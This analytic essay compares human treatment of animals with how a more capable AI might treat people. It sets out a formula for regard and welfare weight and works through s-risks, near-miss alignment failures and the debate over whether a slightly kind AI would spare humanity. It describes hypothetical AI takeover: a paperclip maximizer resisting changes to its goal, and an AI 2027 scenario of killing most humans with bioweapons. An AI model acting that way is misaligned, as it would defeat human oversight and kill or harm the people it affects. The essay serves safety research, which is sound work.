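# Human Treatment of Animals as a Guide to How AI Might Treat People

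## What is being compared, and the terms needed

People discussing what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do to humanity often point to how humans treat animals. Humans are more capable than other species, control much of the land and food those species depend on, and use that control mostly for human purposes. AI systems may one day be in a similar position relative to people. Nobody has seen a more capable kind of agent take charge of humans, so writers look for evidence in the closest known case, in which humans are the stronger side.

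The best-known version of the comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told Time (2023) that AI will get smarter than people and take over, and that anyone who wants to know how that feels should "ask a chicken". He repeated the line in the podcast episode *Godfather of AI* to describe life once humans are no longer the "apex intelligence".

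Chickens are a slightly odd choice, given what Hinton describes elsewhere. Most of the world's chickens exist because people want to eat them or their eggs. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a different scenario from a later interview with Hinton, in which someone tells a moderately intelligent AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and it concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. (Hinton thinks a really smart AI would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to make the world better to live in.) The AI in this scenario has no use for people and would leave nobody alive to be in the chicken's position.

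Popular writing often fails to distinguish such cases. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an article from the animal advocacy group Rise for Animals, starts with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who describes AIs using up resources until people can no longer live on Earth. It then describes a news anchor who puts down poison for the ants in her kitchen, and ends with "human farming", in which AIs breed and slaughter people as humans now do with livestock. People would die out in the first scenario, whereas the last could have more people than today, most of them miserable.

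Asking whether AI will treat people "like animals" is less useful than asking a narrower question: does an agent whose goals involve other beings, but not their welfare, cause more suffering than an agent indifferent to them? Three answers are plausible. Regard for other beings without care for their welfare may be worse than indifference. Even slight care may protect the weaker side. Or neither regard nor care may matter much, because usefulness is the main thing that exposes animals to harm.

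### Indifference, use and regard

*Indifference* means that the other beings are not part of the agent's goals, and the agent affects them only as a side effect. A farmer who drives a combine harvester across a field crushes some mice. The farmer does not care whether they live or die, and would harvest the same way if there were none.

*Use* means treating beings as a means to a goal that something else could also meet. Farmers once kept horses to pull ploughs. When tractors did the work for less, most farmers stopped keeping horses, and breeders bred fewer of them. If an agent takes a cheap substitute and loses interest in the animal, that is good evidence that it was only using the animal.

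An agent has *regard* for beings when its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, are about those beings, for example their number, form, behaviour or survival as a species. Someone who wants tigers to survive in the wild has regard for tigers. Nothing else could substitute for the tigers, because the person doesn't want them for something they provide.

*Welfare weight* is how much of its other goals the agent will give up to make the beings' lives go better for them. An owner who would spend two thousand dollars on surgery for an old dog gives the dog's welfare more weight than one who would spend no more than fifty. The same person can have a high welfare weight for one species and almost none for another, as with the many people who love their dogs but buy the cheapest bacon.

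*Partial concern* is regard in which welfare has little or no weight. For example, a pug breeder may know that a flat face makes it hard for a dog to breathe and still breed for one. This breeder cares a great deal about pugs, in a sense, and would be upset if the breed disappeared.

The ants in the kitchen don't fit neatly into either of these. The anchor kills them on purpose, so their deaths are not a side effect. But she only wants a kitchen without ants, and she has no view about ants elsewhere and no reason to keep any alive. That makes her, like Hinton's carbon dioxide AI, much closer to the farmer with the harvester than to the one with the horses.

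Real people usually combine several of these. A deer hunter may want venison (use), large herds with big antlers (regard) and a quick kill (some welfare weight).

### The agent's goal as a sum

A simple formula keeps the attitudes apart:

**goal = own ends + *a* × (features of the others) + *w* × (their welfare)**

The agent's own ends are whatever it wants that has nothing to do with the other beings. The "features" are what regard can attach to, such as number or form. The two weights, *a* and *w*, are the rates at which the agent trades features and welfare against its own ends.

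The weight *w* determines how much of its own ends an agent will give up to improve the animals' welfare. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and some change would raise the animals' welfare by 100 units. The change is then worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of the agent's own ends, so the agent will make it if that means giving up half a unit and refuse if it means giving up five. An agent with a small positive *w* therefore makes all and only the improvements that require a small enough sacrifice.

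An agent with regard also faces a second kind of loss. A longer muzzle would let the pug breathe, but the breeder would lose some of the flat face, and that loss counts at the rate *a*. Better technology can reduce the first kind of loss, but it may not reduce the second if the feature the agent wants is what hurts the animal.

| Attitude | *a* | *w* | What decides how many of the beings there are |
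|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | Whatever room the agent's own ends happen to leave |
| Use | 0 | 0 | How many the task needs, until a substitute costs less |
| Partial concern | not 0 | 0 or close to it | How many the agent's goal calls for |
| Full concern | any value | large | Partly, how many can live well |
| Malice | any value | below 0 | Partly, how many the agent can make suffer |

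Indifference and use have the same weights, which I think reflects a real similarity between the agents rather than a flaw in the formula. A poultry company wants profit, and birds enter its plans as a means to that, just as feed and electricity do. Both *a* and *w* can therefore be zero while the company raises millions of birds. The company differs from the farmer with the harvester because chickens are worth money and field mice are not. An agent can therefore pass from indifference to use, or back again, without any change in its goals. It need only discover that the beings are good for something, or that something else is better.

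In the interview that Ma reports, Hinton complains that present AIs pursue whatever goal people give them and that "their main concern is not our well-being". In the formula's terms, he is claiming that *w* is low. This leaves open both *a* and whether people would be useful, the two things the narrower question depends on.

The formula oversimplifies how people think. People don't have fixed exchange rates, and many consider suffering caused by cruelty worse than an equal amount that nobody intended.

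### Measuring suffering

Comparing these agents requires a measure of the harm they do, and a simple one will serve:

**suffering = number of beings × time × intensity**

Only the difference from a *baseline* counts: what would have happened to the beings, and how many would have existed, without the agent's goal.

A goal that multiplies beings can cause more suffering than one that kills them. Suppose one agent kills 1,000 animals, each of which takes an hour to die and suffers at an intensity of 10. The total suffering is 1,000 × 1 × 10 = 10,000, and it stops growing when the last animal dies. A second agent wants 1,000 such animals alive at all times, so it replaces each one that dies, and it keeps them in conditions that cause suffering at an intensity of only 1. This adds 1,000 every hour. After ten hours the second agent has caused as much suffering as the first, and after a year (8,760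 hours) it has caused 876 times as much.

The essay *S-risks fates worse than extinction* makes the same argument about humanity (an s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history). Extinction affects everyone who would otherwise exist and destroys all the value their lives would have had. A catastrophe could be worse still if it created additional beings whose lives were worse than never existing. Farming resembles the second agent in the example. Farmers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, and the process continued because other animals replaced them.

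How much suffering we attribute to farming depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Without the demand for eggs, a hen on an egg farm would never have hatched, so all the suffering in her life counts as caused by the farm. A mouse killed by a harvester would have lived anyway and would have died anyway, quite possibly from hunger or a fox. To find the suffering the farmer added, we take the suffering in the mouse's death and subtract what it would have suffered in the weeks it lost and in the death it would otherwise have had. The farmer might have added little suffering, or even reduced it.

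Intensity is the least reliable part of the measure because no instrument can measure it, and comparisons across species are especially uncertain. Brian Tomasik, who writes about future suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one person. Many animal advocates would count a cow's experience as much more than 1/28 of a human's. The choice of weighting can change a total by a factor of ten, so only very large differences between totals deserve trust.

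The measure also leaves out happiness and the loss of life itself, so an agent that causes more suffering is not necessarily worse. An agent that killed everyone painlessly in their sleep would score zero or below, yet most people would regard that as one of the worst things that could happen. They can accept all the measure's figures and still prefer a world with more suffering to an empty one.

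### The paperclip maximizer, the near miss and s-risks

The standard example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximizer, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team of programmers might build it by making a big mistake in designing its goals. It would resist any attempt to change the goal and turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

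In an exchange reprinted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that the paperclip maximizer doesn't hate people, but they consist of atoms it could make into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer paperclips. Caplan, replying to a separate point on Yudkowsky's list, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". This could be called use, since the AI takes people's atoms, but it doesn't need people in particular, and rock would work as well. Use causes a lot of suffering when the agent needs the beings alive.

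Even a paperclip maximizer, like any AI with a large project, has reasons to run experiments and simulations, for example to predict how other agents will act. Detailed enough simulations of people or animals might be able to suffer. Whether software can suffer is an open philosophical question, but if it can, Reducing Suffering points out that nothing in the maximizer's goal would stop it from simulating creatures in unbearable pain. This would again be a move from indifference to use. A maximizer that kills everyone quickly and one that goes on to run a trillion painful simulations have the same goal, but their results differ enormously on the measure above.

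A *near miss* is an attempt to give an AI human values that gets most of them right but fails in a way that causes great harm. This differs from the term's use in workplace safety, where it means an accident that almost happened. Tomasik gives two toy cases. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI produces the worst world it can by human standards. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI for a universe full of happy creatures, but its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that suffer from severe mental illness.

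The formula represents these cases differently. SignFlip turns *w* into −*w*, which makes the AI accidentally malicious. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI is strongly committed to the existence of a great many minds, but what it tracks as "welfare" isn't their welfare. In effect, it has a large *a* and a *w* near zero, so its concern is partial. Tomasik thinks it plausible that many near-miss AIs would cause much more suffering than a paperclip maximizer, but he doesn't think this is obvious for near misses as a whole.

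Small sign errors do occur. Center on Long-Term Risk cites a case at OpenAI in which researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible. Tomasik's animal example is the Buddhist custom of releasing captive animals as an act of mercy. Concern for the animals has created a trade in which hunters trap birds to sell for release, and sometimes trap the same birds again afterwards.

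An AI could also develop partial concern even if its engineers made no mistakes. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, which announces a paper on the subject, warns of AI that is successfully aligned with present human values when those values don't prioritize preventing suffering. The AI's low *w* would then accurately reflect the human values it was aligned with.

Writers define s-risks (suffering risks) in slightly different ways. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) refers to "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) refers to severe suffering on an astronomical scale. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now, so even all of today's animal farming would not qualify.

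Baumann sorts s-risks into three kinds:

- **Incidental** s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some goal causes a lot of suffering that nobody was after. Factory farms and animal experiments are the small-scale precedents.
- **Agential** s-risks arise when an agent wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat.
- **Natural** s-risks involve no powerful agent. The precedent is the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals live with. If people carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would count the resulting suffering as incidental, even though the animals would go through exactly the same things.

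Near misses are hard to classify in this scheme. Center on Long-Term Risk lists them as agential, including the case of an AI with a flawed idea of happiness, while Tomasik describes the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds as only incidental.

The bigger difficulty for this question is how broad the incidental kind is. It covers agents who, in Baumann's description, are either indifferent to the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but won't give up enough of their other goals to do so; in the formula, *w* is zero or too small. But an agent can be indifferent to suffering without being indifferent to the beings who suffer. The paperclip maximizer, the poultry company and the pug breeder could all count as incidental causes. So could someone who loves untouched nature and wants to spread it across the galaxy, an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The paperclip maximizer doesn't care whether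 any animals exist, while the nature lover wants as many living planets as possible.

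## The case that regard without care is worse than indifference

The main argument that partial concern is worse than indifference is that an indifferent agent has no reason to replace the beings it kills, while an agent that wants them to exist will keep making more. If that agent doesn't also care how their lives go, it will keep them in whatever conditions take the fewest resources or bring out the feature it likes.

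A cheap substitute can end the suffering of beings when an agent merely uses them, but not when the agent values their existence in itself without caring about their welfare. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that people who value untouched nature for its own sake would not be satisfied with digital minds instead.

The argument has much force only for agents that want a great many beings. A collector may keep a dozen rare parrots in miserable cages, but a dozen parrots can add only a limited amount of suffering.

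### Near misses and minds like ours

Brian Tomasik's near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering applies this reasoning to AI. An AI with a goal like making paperclips has no reason to create anything like a person, except perhaps during its research. As designers bring an AI's goals closer to human values, those goals become more likely to involve creating minds, especially the kind people sympathise with. If the designers then get some other part of those values wrong, the AI may fill the universe with creatures that can suffer much as humans do.

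The two kinds of goal also differ in how much upkeep they need. Tomasik points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a finished paperclip may last a long time before it needs replacing. Good experiences last only as long as something keeps running the minds that have them. Paperclip factories might not need many minds, since a few intelligent supervisors can run a fixed manufacturing process. A universe full of paperclips could therefore be mostly dead matter, whereas an AI that values human-like experience would fill its universe with minds on purpose.

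SignFlip, the case of the misplaced minus sign, doesn't belong in this argument, since hardly anyone doubts that malice is worse than indifference. Without it, the argument has to rest on less extreme cases, which weakens it considerably. Tomasik thinks SignFlip and more realistic cases like it could be so devastating that, even if they are unlikely, they might make near misses especially dangerous overall.

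The most useful of these is MisconfiguredMinds, in which the AI tries to create happy minds but creates mentally ill ones. Because it isn't trying to make anyone suffer, Tomasik expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower than in SignFlip. The total could still be enormous because there would be so many minds.

Tomasik describes a fairly mundane way that even a very capable AI could make such a mistake. Its designers regard an empty universe as a waste and want huge numbers of simulated human lives. The AI leaves some detail out of the simulated brains to save computing power, and the resulting people develop mental disorders, or go mad because their surroundings are so alien. An agent with a large *a* and a *w* near zero would have every reason to leave out that detail, since it gains from having more minds but not from keeping them sane.

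Animal advocates face an awkward version of the same problem. The near-miss essay estimates that the computing power needed to simulate one human could simulate 28 cows, though Reducing Suffering cautions that the requirement may depend more on synapses, or on something else, than on the number of neurons. Suppose advocates convince people that cows matter, so people ask the AI for happy cows, and it misunderstands happiness in cows as badly as it did in humans. Someone who counts a cow's experience as a quarter of a human's would then count 28 × ¼ = 7 times as much suffering as in a universe of misconfigured humans. Someone who counts it as 1/28 would see no difference.

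Extending the AI's regard to more kinds of beings without correcting its idea of welfare could therefore make things worse. Tomasik suspects the effect would be even larger for digital minds if they take far fewer resources to make than biological ones. People who only want to prevent suffering would be safer in this respect, because they wouldn't ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds.

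Tomasik draws near-miss risk as a curve that rises and then falls as people do more research on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend). Without any such research, the AI's goals would have little to do with people, so the risk would be about zero. The risk would be zero again if the research were perfect, because the AI's goals would match people's. It peaks somewhere in between, when designers know enough to point an AI at human values but not enough to stay in control and correct their mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise warns that a marginal improvement in alignment could increase near-miss risk. Nobody knows where the peak is or which side of it current research is on. The curve is based on reasoning rather than data, and it leaves out every other way an AI could cause suffering.

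Partial concern can also come from an AI faithfully copying flawed human values, as Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran warn in *The moral blind spot in AI governance*. Their scenarios include expanding wild animal suffering, optimizing for measures that leave suffering out, and "replicating lives containing severe, chronic suffering". Such an AI might fully understand ordinary human lives, including the years of back pain, and still create a trillion of them because people think human life is precious.

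Leighton and Veldran put killing people because they are in the way, or for the material in their bodies, in a separate category for misaligned AI. The two categories roughly match partial concern and indifference, though the misaligned category also includes exploiting humans as a resource. Their table doesn't include the likelihood of any scenario or the amount of suffering it would involve. It supports the claim that partial concern could cause suffering on a huge scale, which is weaker than the claim that partial concern would cause more suffering than indifference.

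### Farmed anteaters and engineered office workers

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests. In one of his stories, humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals right next to ant colonies, and kill them there. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. This saddens the humans, but they carry on because the arrangement gives them the most satisfaction on average.

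The story illustrates how an attempt to make an agent care can give it a reason to breed victims. The ants presumably wanted protection from anteaters, but they got humans whose goal was to kill anteaters, which requires a steady supply of anteaters. Humans with no interest in either species would never have built the farms. The humans' sadness means they give the ants' welfare some weight, but not enough to change what they do.

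Conitzer comments that the ants, if they understood, would think this worse than having no humans around. The comparison needed here is with indifferent humans, not absent ones, and indifferent humans often pour concrete over ant nests. Most of the suffering in the story may also be the anteaters', which makes it a clearer warning about goals that multiply beings than about what happens to the beings the agent was meant to serve.

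Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI will have options people can't imagine, just as ants can't imagine a farm. This makes partial concern harder to guard against, because the AI may find bad ways of satisfying a goal that its designers didn't think to forbid.

A second story involves beings much more like us. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how a race to build advanced AI might unfold. In the ending where the leading company doesn't slow down, an AI expands its factories and solar panels until the remaining people are in the way. In mid-2030 it kills most of them within hours using biological weapons, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for later study or revival.

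Up to this point the AI treats people much as a builder treats ants. But by 2035, Earth has bioengineered human-like creatures, which are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms all day, look at readouts of what is going on, and excitedly approve of everything. This satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier AI whose goals shaped its successors. Presumably those drives formed when training rewarded Agent-4 for work its human overseers liked.

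The AI in this story wants approval, which people used to provide, but it kills them anyway because it can design creatures that approve more reliably. An AI can have regard for a human-like feature without protecting any actual humans, just as people can love corgis without protecting wolves.

The passage is weaker evidence about suffering, because the creatures seem to be having a good time. If an AI wants enthusiasm, the easiest way to get it may be to make creatures that really are enthusiastic, and it would then produce happy lives without caring about happiness. Partial concern causes suffering when the feature the agent wants comes with suffering, or when removing the suffering would take effort or resources. An AI that wanted people to struggle bravely against hardship would therefore be more worrying.

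### A toy comparison

A toy example shows how much duration and numbers can matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

An indifferent agent kills 8 billion people within a week. To be generous to the other side, count every one of them as in distress for the whole week:

**8 billion people × 1 week = 8 billion person-weeks of distress**

An agent with partial concern instead keeps 10 billion altered people for 50 years, or about 2,600 weeks. Its people are fine most of the time, but they spend a tenth of it in distress, at the same intensity as the first agent's victims:

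**10 billion people × 2,600 weeks × 0.1 = 2,600 billion person-weeks of distress**

Over the 50 years, the second agent causes 325 times as much distress as the first. It matches the first agent's total after eight weeks, and would match it over the full 50 years even if it kept just 31 million people. The totals would be equal only if an hour of dying were 325 times as bad as an hour of the altered people's distress.

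These are gross totals, but the measure is supposed to count only the difference from a baseline. Suppose that without either agent, 8 billion ordinary people would have lived through the same 50 years and also spent a tenth of their time in distress, for a total of 2,080 billion person-weeks. Compared with that baseline, the second agent has added only 520 billion, all of it because there are 2 billion more people. The first agent has prevented 2,072 billion by killing everyone.

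The gap between the two agents is the same as before, since the baseline is the same for both. But most of it now consists of ordinary human unhappiness, the kind almost everyone thinks is worth enduring to be alive. Someone who accepts the argument with these numbers should probably also accept that the world as it is contains more suffering than an empty one, and may reasonably not care about that. The argument matters more in practice if the altered people are in distress much more often than ordinary people, or if there are vastly more of them.

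### Why a small welfare weight may change nothing

It may seem strange that the second agent leaves its people in distress at all, if it gives their welfare any weight. The formula for the agent's goal explains why it might. It implies that the agent makes an improvement only if:

**w × welfare gained > own ends given up + *a* × features lost**

Suppose that a year without distress for one person counts as one unit of welfare. Curing everyone in the toy example would gain 10 billion × 50 × 0.1 = 50 billion units. Suppose also that the cure leaves the features alone, is all-or-nothing, and uses up 1 billion units of the agent's own ends. The agent will then provide it only if *w* is above 1/50, or 0.02. An agent with a *w* of 0.03 cures everyone, but one with a *w* of 0.01 values the cure at 500 million units and refuses, so its people live just as they would if *w* were zero.

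A small increase in care can therefore change an agent's decision, even if the care it already had made no difference. A lower cost can also change the decision. If better technology reduced the cost from 1 billion units to 400 million, the agent with a *w* of 0.01 would go ahead.

Even a very rich AI might not make every improvement to people's welfare. Suppose the agent has so many resources that helping people barely sets back its own ends. The rule then becomes *w* × welfare gained > *a* × features lost. The agent's wealth no longer matters, and the decision depends on how much it cares about welfare compared with the feature. If an AI wants people to go on living exactly as they did in 2026, it may refuse to cure a painful disease even when the cure would take none of its resources.

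Something similar happens in another of Conitzer's stories. Humans spread across the galaxy to protect the ants, and even plan to move the Earth to keep it safe as the sun ages. But they treat the ant hill as sacred and won't modify it, so the ants can't settle other planets even if they would like to.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models human values as depending on a list of attributes, such as happiness, where more of each is always better. It then considers an AI that also wants more of every attribute but trades them off at different rates. If people value *x* twice as much as *y*, for instance, the AI might value *y* twice as much as *x*.

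Given enough power, such an AI will reach an outcome where it can't get more of one attribute without giving up some of another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, each outcome of this kind is ranked highest under some goal that gives every attribute a positive weight. If people consider even one of these outcomes terrible, an AI could value everything they value and still bring it about.

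Their example is a restaurant run by an AI that cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Better ingredients make customers happier but mean fewer meals. Some such AIs will give up customer satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible, even though they always prefer happier customers, all else being equal. If meals stand for the number of lives and satisfaction for how good those lives are, such an AI would fill the world with people and sacrifice nothing for their welfare.

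Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whose work this model builds on, found conditions under which leaving an attribute out of an AI's goal (a *w* of exactly zero) always leads to catastrophe. Cross and colleagues show only that harmful goals also exist among those that leave nothing out. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and how bad the outcome can get depends heavily on which combinations of attributes are possible. Their AI also never turns down a free improvement, while an AI with a *w* of zero might well do so.

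### Assumptions that reverse the result

The toy example's most questionable assumption is probably that the indifferent agent causes no more harm after a week, when everyone is dead. Suppose the agent then runs experiments on a billion simulated minds for 100 years, and they are in distress half the time. This adds 1 billion × 5,200 × 0.5 = 2,600 billion person-weeks, which is as much as the partially concerned agent causes. With 10 billion simulated minds, the indifferent agent would cause roughly ten times as much distress as the partially concerned one.

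In 2014, Tomasik compared totals of this sort for two kinds of AI, using what he calls made-up scores in arbitrary units. One is a typical "rogue" AI with goals unrelated to human values, such as a paperclip maximizer, and the other is a "human-inspired" AI. Negative scores stand for suffering, and positive scores for suffering prevented.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
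| Workers and other sub-processes that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Making the physical universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| New ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
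| **Sum** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

The sums are nearly equal, and Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars", so they don't show that human-inspired AI is worse. The individual rows are more informative. The largest harm that only the human-inspired AI causes comes from simulations that people would want for their own sake. Tomasik's examples include violent video games with conscious monsters, and insects that spiders eat on the ceiling of a room where people are having a party. The insects are there because the people want a realistic party, not because they are cruel.

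The human-inspired AI has some human empathy, though, so it isn't a pure case of partial concern. Tomasik expects empathy to make its experiments less painful, and he gives it 50 points for finding ways to reduce suffering that nobody can imagine yet. Adjusting his scores for an AI with human interests but no empathy means returning the experiments to −80, removing the 50 points, and leaving out the sadists, who are malicious. The sum becomes about −283, a third worse than the rogue AI. But this ranking depends on the guess of −100 for valued simulations, a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Cutting it to −20 would bring the sum to about −203 and make the rogue AI worse again.

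Reducing Suffering's near-miss essay gives two reasons why near-miss AIs might not cause more suffering overall. One is that an AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds may have absorbed enough of human values to avoid the worst things, such as creating people who are tortured or animals that are eaten alive. A paperclip maximizer would have no such inhibition when it runs simulations. This is a good objection if the intensity of suffering varies a lot. If an hour of torture is 10,000 times as bad as an hour of mild depression, a few tortured minds can outweigh a great many depressed ones.

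Tomasik's other reason is that a near-miss AI might misunderstand sentience. If it fills the universe with things it mistakes for minds, there may be nobody there to suffer. He is comparing near-miss AI with successfully aligned AI, which might create far more sentient beings. His point also weakens the comparison with paperclip maximizers, because the argument depends on the AI creating human-like minds accurately enough that they can suffer while getting their welfare wrong, and there may not be many ways to be wrong to that degree.

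Experience with animals also gives some reason for doubt. Mercy releases show that concern can backfire, but Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes. He isn't confident the same would hold for a powerful AI, because the possible harm is so much larger.

The result also depends on how often the altered people suffer. The toy example assumes a tenth of the time, but an agent that wanted cheerful people could make that figure far lower. The two agents would cause equal distress if the altered people were in distress about 0.03 per cent of the time, or a little under three hours a year. The creatures in *AI 2027* may well suffer less than that.

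Finally, the threshold rule is much less worrying if the agent can fix a problem once for everybody. A farmer who wants to give a million hens more space has to pay for each hen's space. An AI that designs its own people could correct a flaw in the design, and everyone it made afterwards would benefit. In the toy example, a *w* of one in a billion would still make the complete cure worth 50 units of the AI's own ends, and a one-off correction might take less than that. The more people the AI made, the more the correction would be worth to it. A small weight can also be enough when improvements come in small steps and the first ones take few resources, since the agent can make those and stop. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a broadly similar argument that even slight care would probably keep people alive, because a powerful AI could look after them while giving up very little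 of its other goals.

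## The case that even slight care protects the weaker side

Paul Christiano accepts that people kill many cows, but thinks they also care a little about cows getting what cows want, an attitude he calls kindness. People kill cows because it gets them something else, such as beef, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. Christiano measures kindness by the share of resources an agent would spend helping whatever weaker agents exist, and puts humanity's share at well over a millionth. This is a modest claim, since a millionth of a $50,000 salary is five cents.

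An AI would lose very little by sparing people, according to two estimates. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main loss from sparing people is delay. An AI that builds as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable might slow it down by about a month. Nearly everything it could ever use is in other star systems and galaxies, so a month makes little difference to the total. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). His best guess is a delay of less than a month, and he thinks it would very likely be less than a year. He expects the AI to lose well below a billionth of its eventual resources.

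An AI could be a thousand times less kind than humans and still spare people if doing so takes a billionth of its resources, or a million times less kind if it takes a trillionth.

An AI might have no kindness at all. Christiano reads Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky as about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness, and he thinks this is far too confident. Humans are the only example so far of a very capable mind, and they have some kindness among a mess of other preferences. A preference that takes up a billionth of an agent's resources barely hinders the agent, so training would put little pressure on an AI to lose that preference. AIs also learn by imitating people, and their trainers reward them for at least appearing kind. Christiano could accept a probability of around 50 per cent, or somewhat lower, that an AI would be slightly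 kind, but not one near zero.

One example is weak evidence, and people may have chosen to ask about kindness because they happen to have it. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether it would kill them, so the question doesn't depend on human quirks. He finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness is a serious liability in enough of that training, the AI will eventually stop being kind.

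None of this makes Christiano relaxed about AI takeover, which he thinks has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

### Cost relative to wealth

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would collectively spend more than that on things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The same $100 would be a serious expense for a family living on $1,000 a year. If looking after weaker beings takes a fixed amount, that amount becomes a smaller share of an agent's wealth as the agent gets richer. On this argument, an agent that always gives the same share will treat weaker beings better as it gets richer, and a vastly rich AI could be much better to people than people have been to animals.

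This only follows if extra resources matter less to an agent the more it has. Suppose that each doubling of its resources is worth the same to the agent. Giving up one of its *R* units then sets back its own ends by roughly 1/*R* when *R* is large. Suppose also that the agent values the improvement in the weaker side's welfare at 0.0001 and must give up one unit to bring it about. With 1,000 units, it would lose about 0.001 by helping, so it refuses. With a million units, it would lose only about 0.000001, so it helps. But if the agent values every unit equally, as a paperclip maximizer would, helping sets it back by a full unit however rich it is, so it never helps.

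A commenter on Greenblatt's post makes this objection using the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than choosing an apple one time in a hundred. A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and an AI that slightly likes people may still like a galaxy full of something else much more.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the agent will give up a small share of what it has even after learning how much it could do with that share. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would not spare people. Another commenter considers this willingness to give up a share a human quirk that an advanced mind is unlikely to have, and Greenblatt doesn't find that obvious.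 I think this is the weakest point in the argument, because even if sparing people takes only a small fraction of an AI's resources, whether the AI would see that as a small sacrifice depends on the shape of its preferences, and nobody knows much about those.

How people treat animals partly supports the prediction about wealth. Starving people will eat nearly anything, and most of those who buy land for nature reserves are rich. But people also eat more meat as they get richer. Wealth helps animals when protecting them has a fixed price, as with a fence around a forest, but it may not help them when the price rises with consumption.

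### A small kindness can be outweighed

A contributor to the thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) objects that humanity devotes far more resources to "animal wrongs" than to animal rights. More than a millionth of humanity's resources may go to helping animals, but much more goes to producing meat, cheese and eggs. According to *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals*, in Nautilus, people raise and kill over 200 billion vertebrates each year, about 25 for every living person. An AI that was slightly kind but had a strong reason to harm people could treat them just as badly.

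This is clearly right about farm animals, and Christiano's account of the cows already allows for it. The outcome depends on how the two motives compare in each decision, which total spending doesn't show. A family that eats chicken every night may also brake for a pigeon, because stopping the car takes a second, while giving up chicken changes every dinner. Christiano's argument is about an AI that could spare people as easily as the family spares the pigeon. If the AI had a use for people that required hurting them, its willingness to spend a billionth of its resources on them would do little to protect them.

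A related problem, and a harder one to answer, is that when sparing people takes almost no resources, slight preferences other than care can also decide whether the AI does it. Christiano acknowledges that even tiny preferences "one way or the other" would matter more than the resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asks why the small preference that wins should be the one people want. The AI might slightly prefer an Earth that is more beautiful, or more law-abiding, or has more rewarding work for a personal assistant to do.

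The agent must then weigh welfare against features, as any very rich agent must, and a weight on welfare (*w*) of one in a billion may make no difference if the weight on features (*a*) is one in a million and the feature hurts. An AI trained on human text and ratings would have encountered many human features it could come to care about. Greenblatt thinks its preferences would probably become less specific as it reflected on them, and puts the chance that motives of this sort would lead it to kill a large share of people at only 8 per cent.

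### Caring in the right way

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that the small preference would be kindness at all. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish an AI that has all human values at a low weight from one that has some human-like values and lacks the rest. Christiano's hopes depend on something like the first, at least where caring about others is concerned, but Soares and Yudkowsky expect something more like the second.

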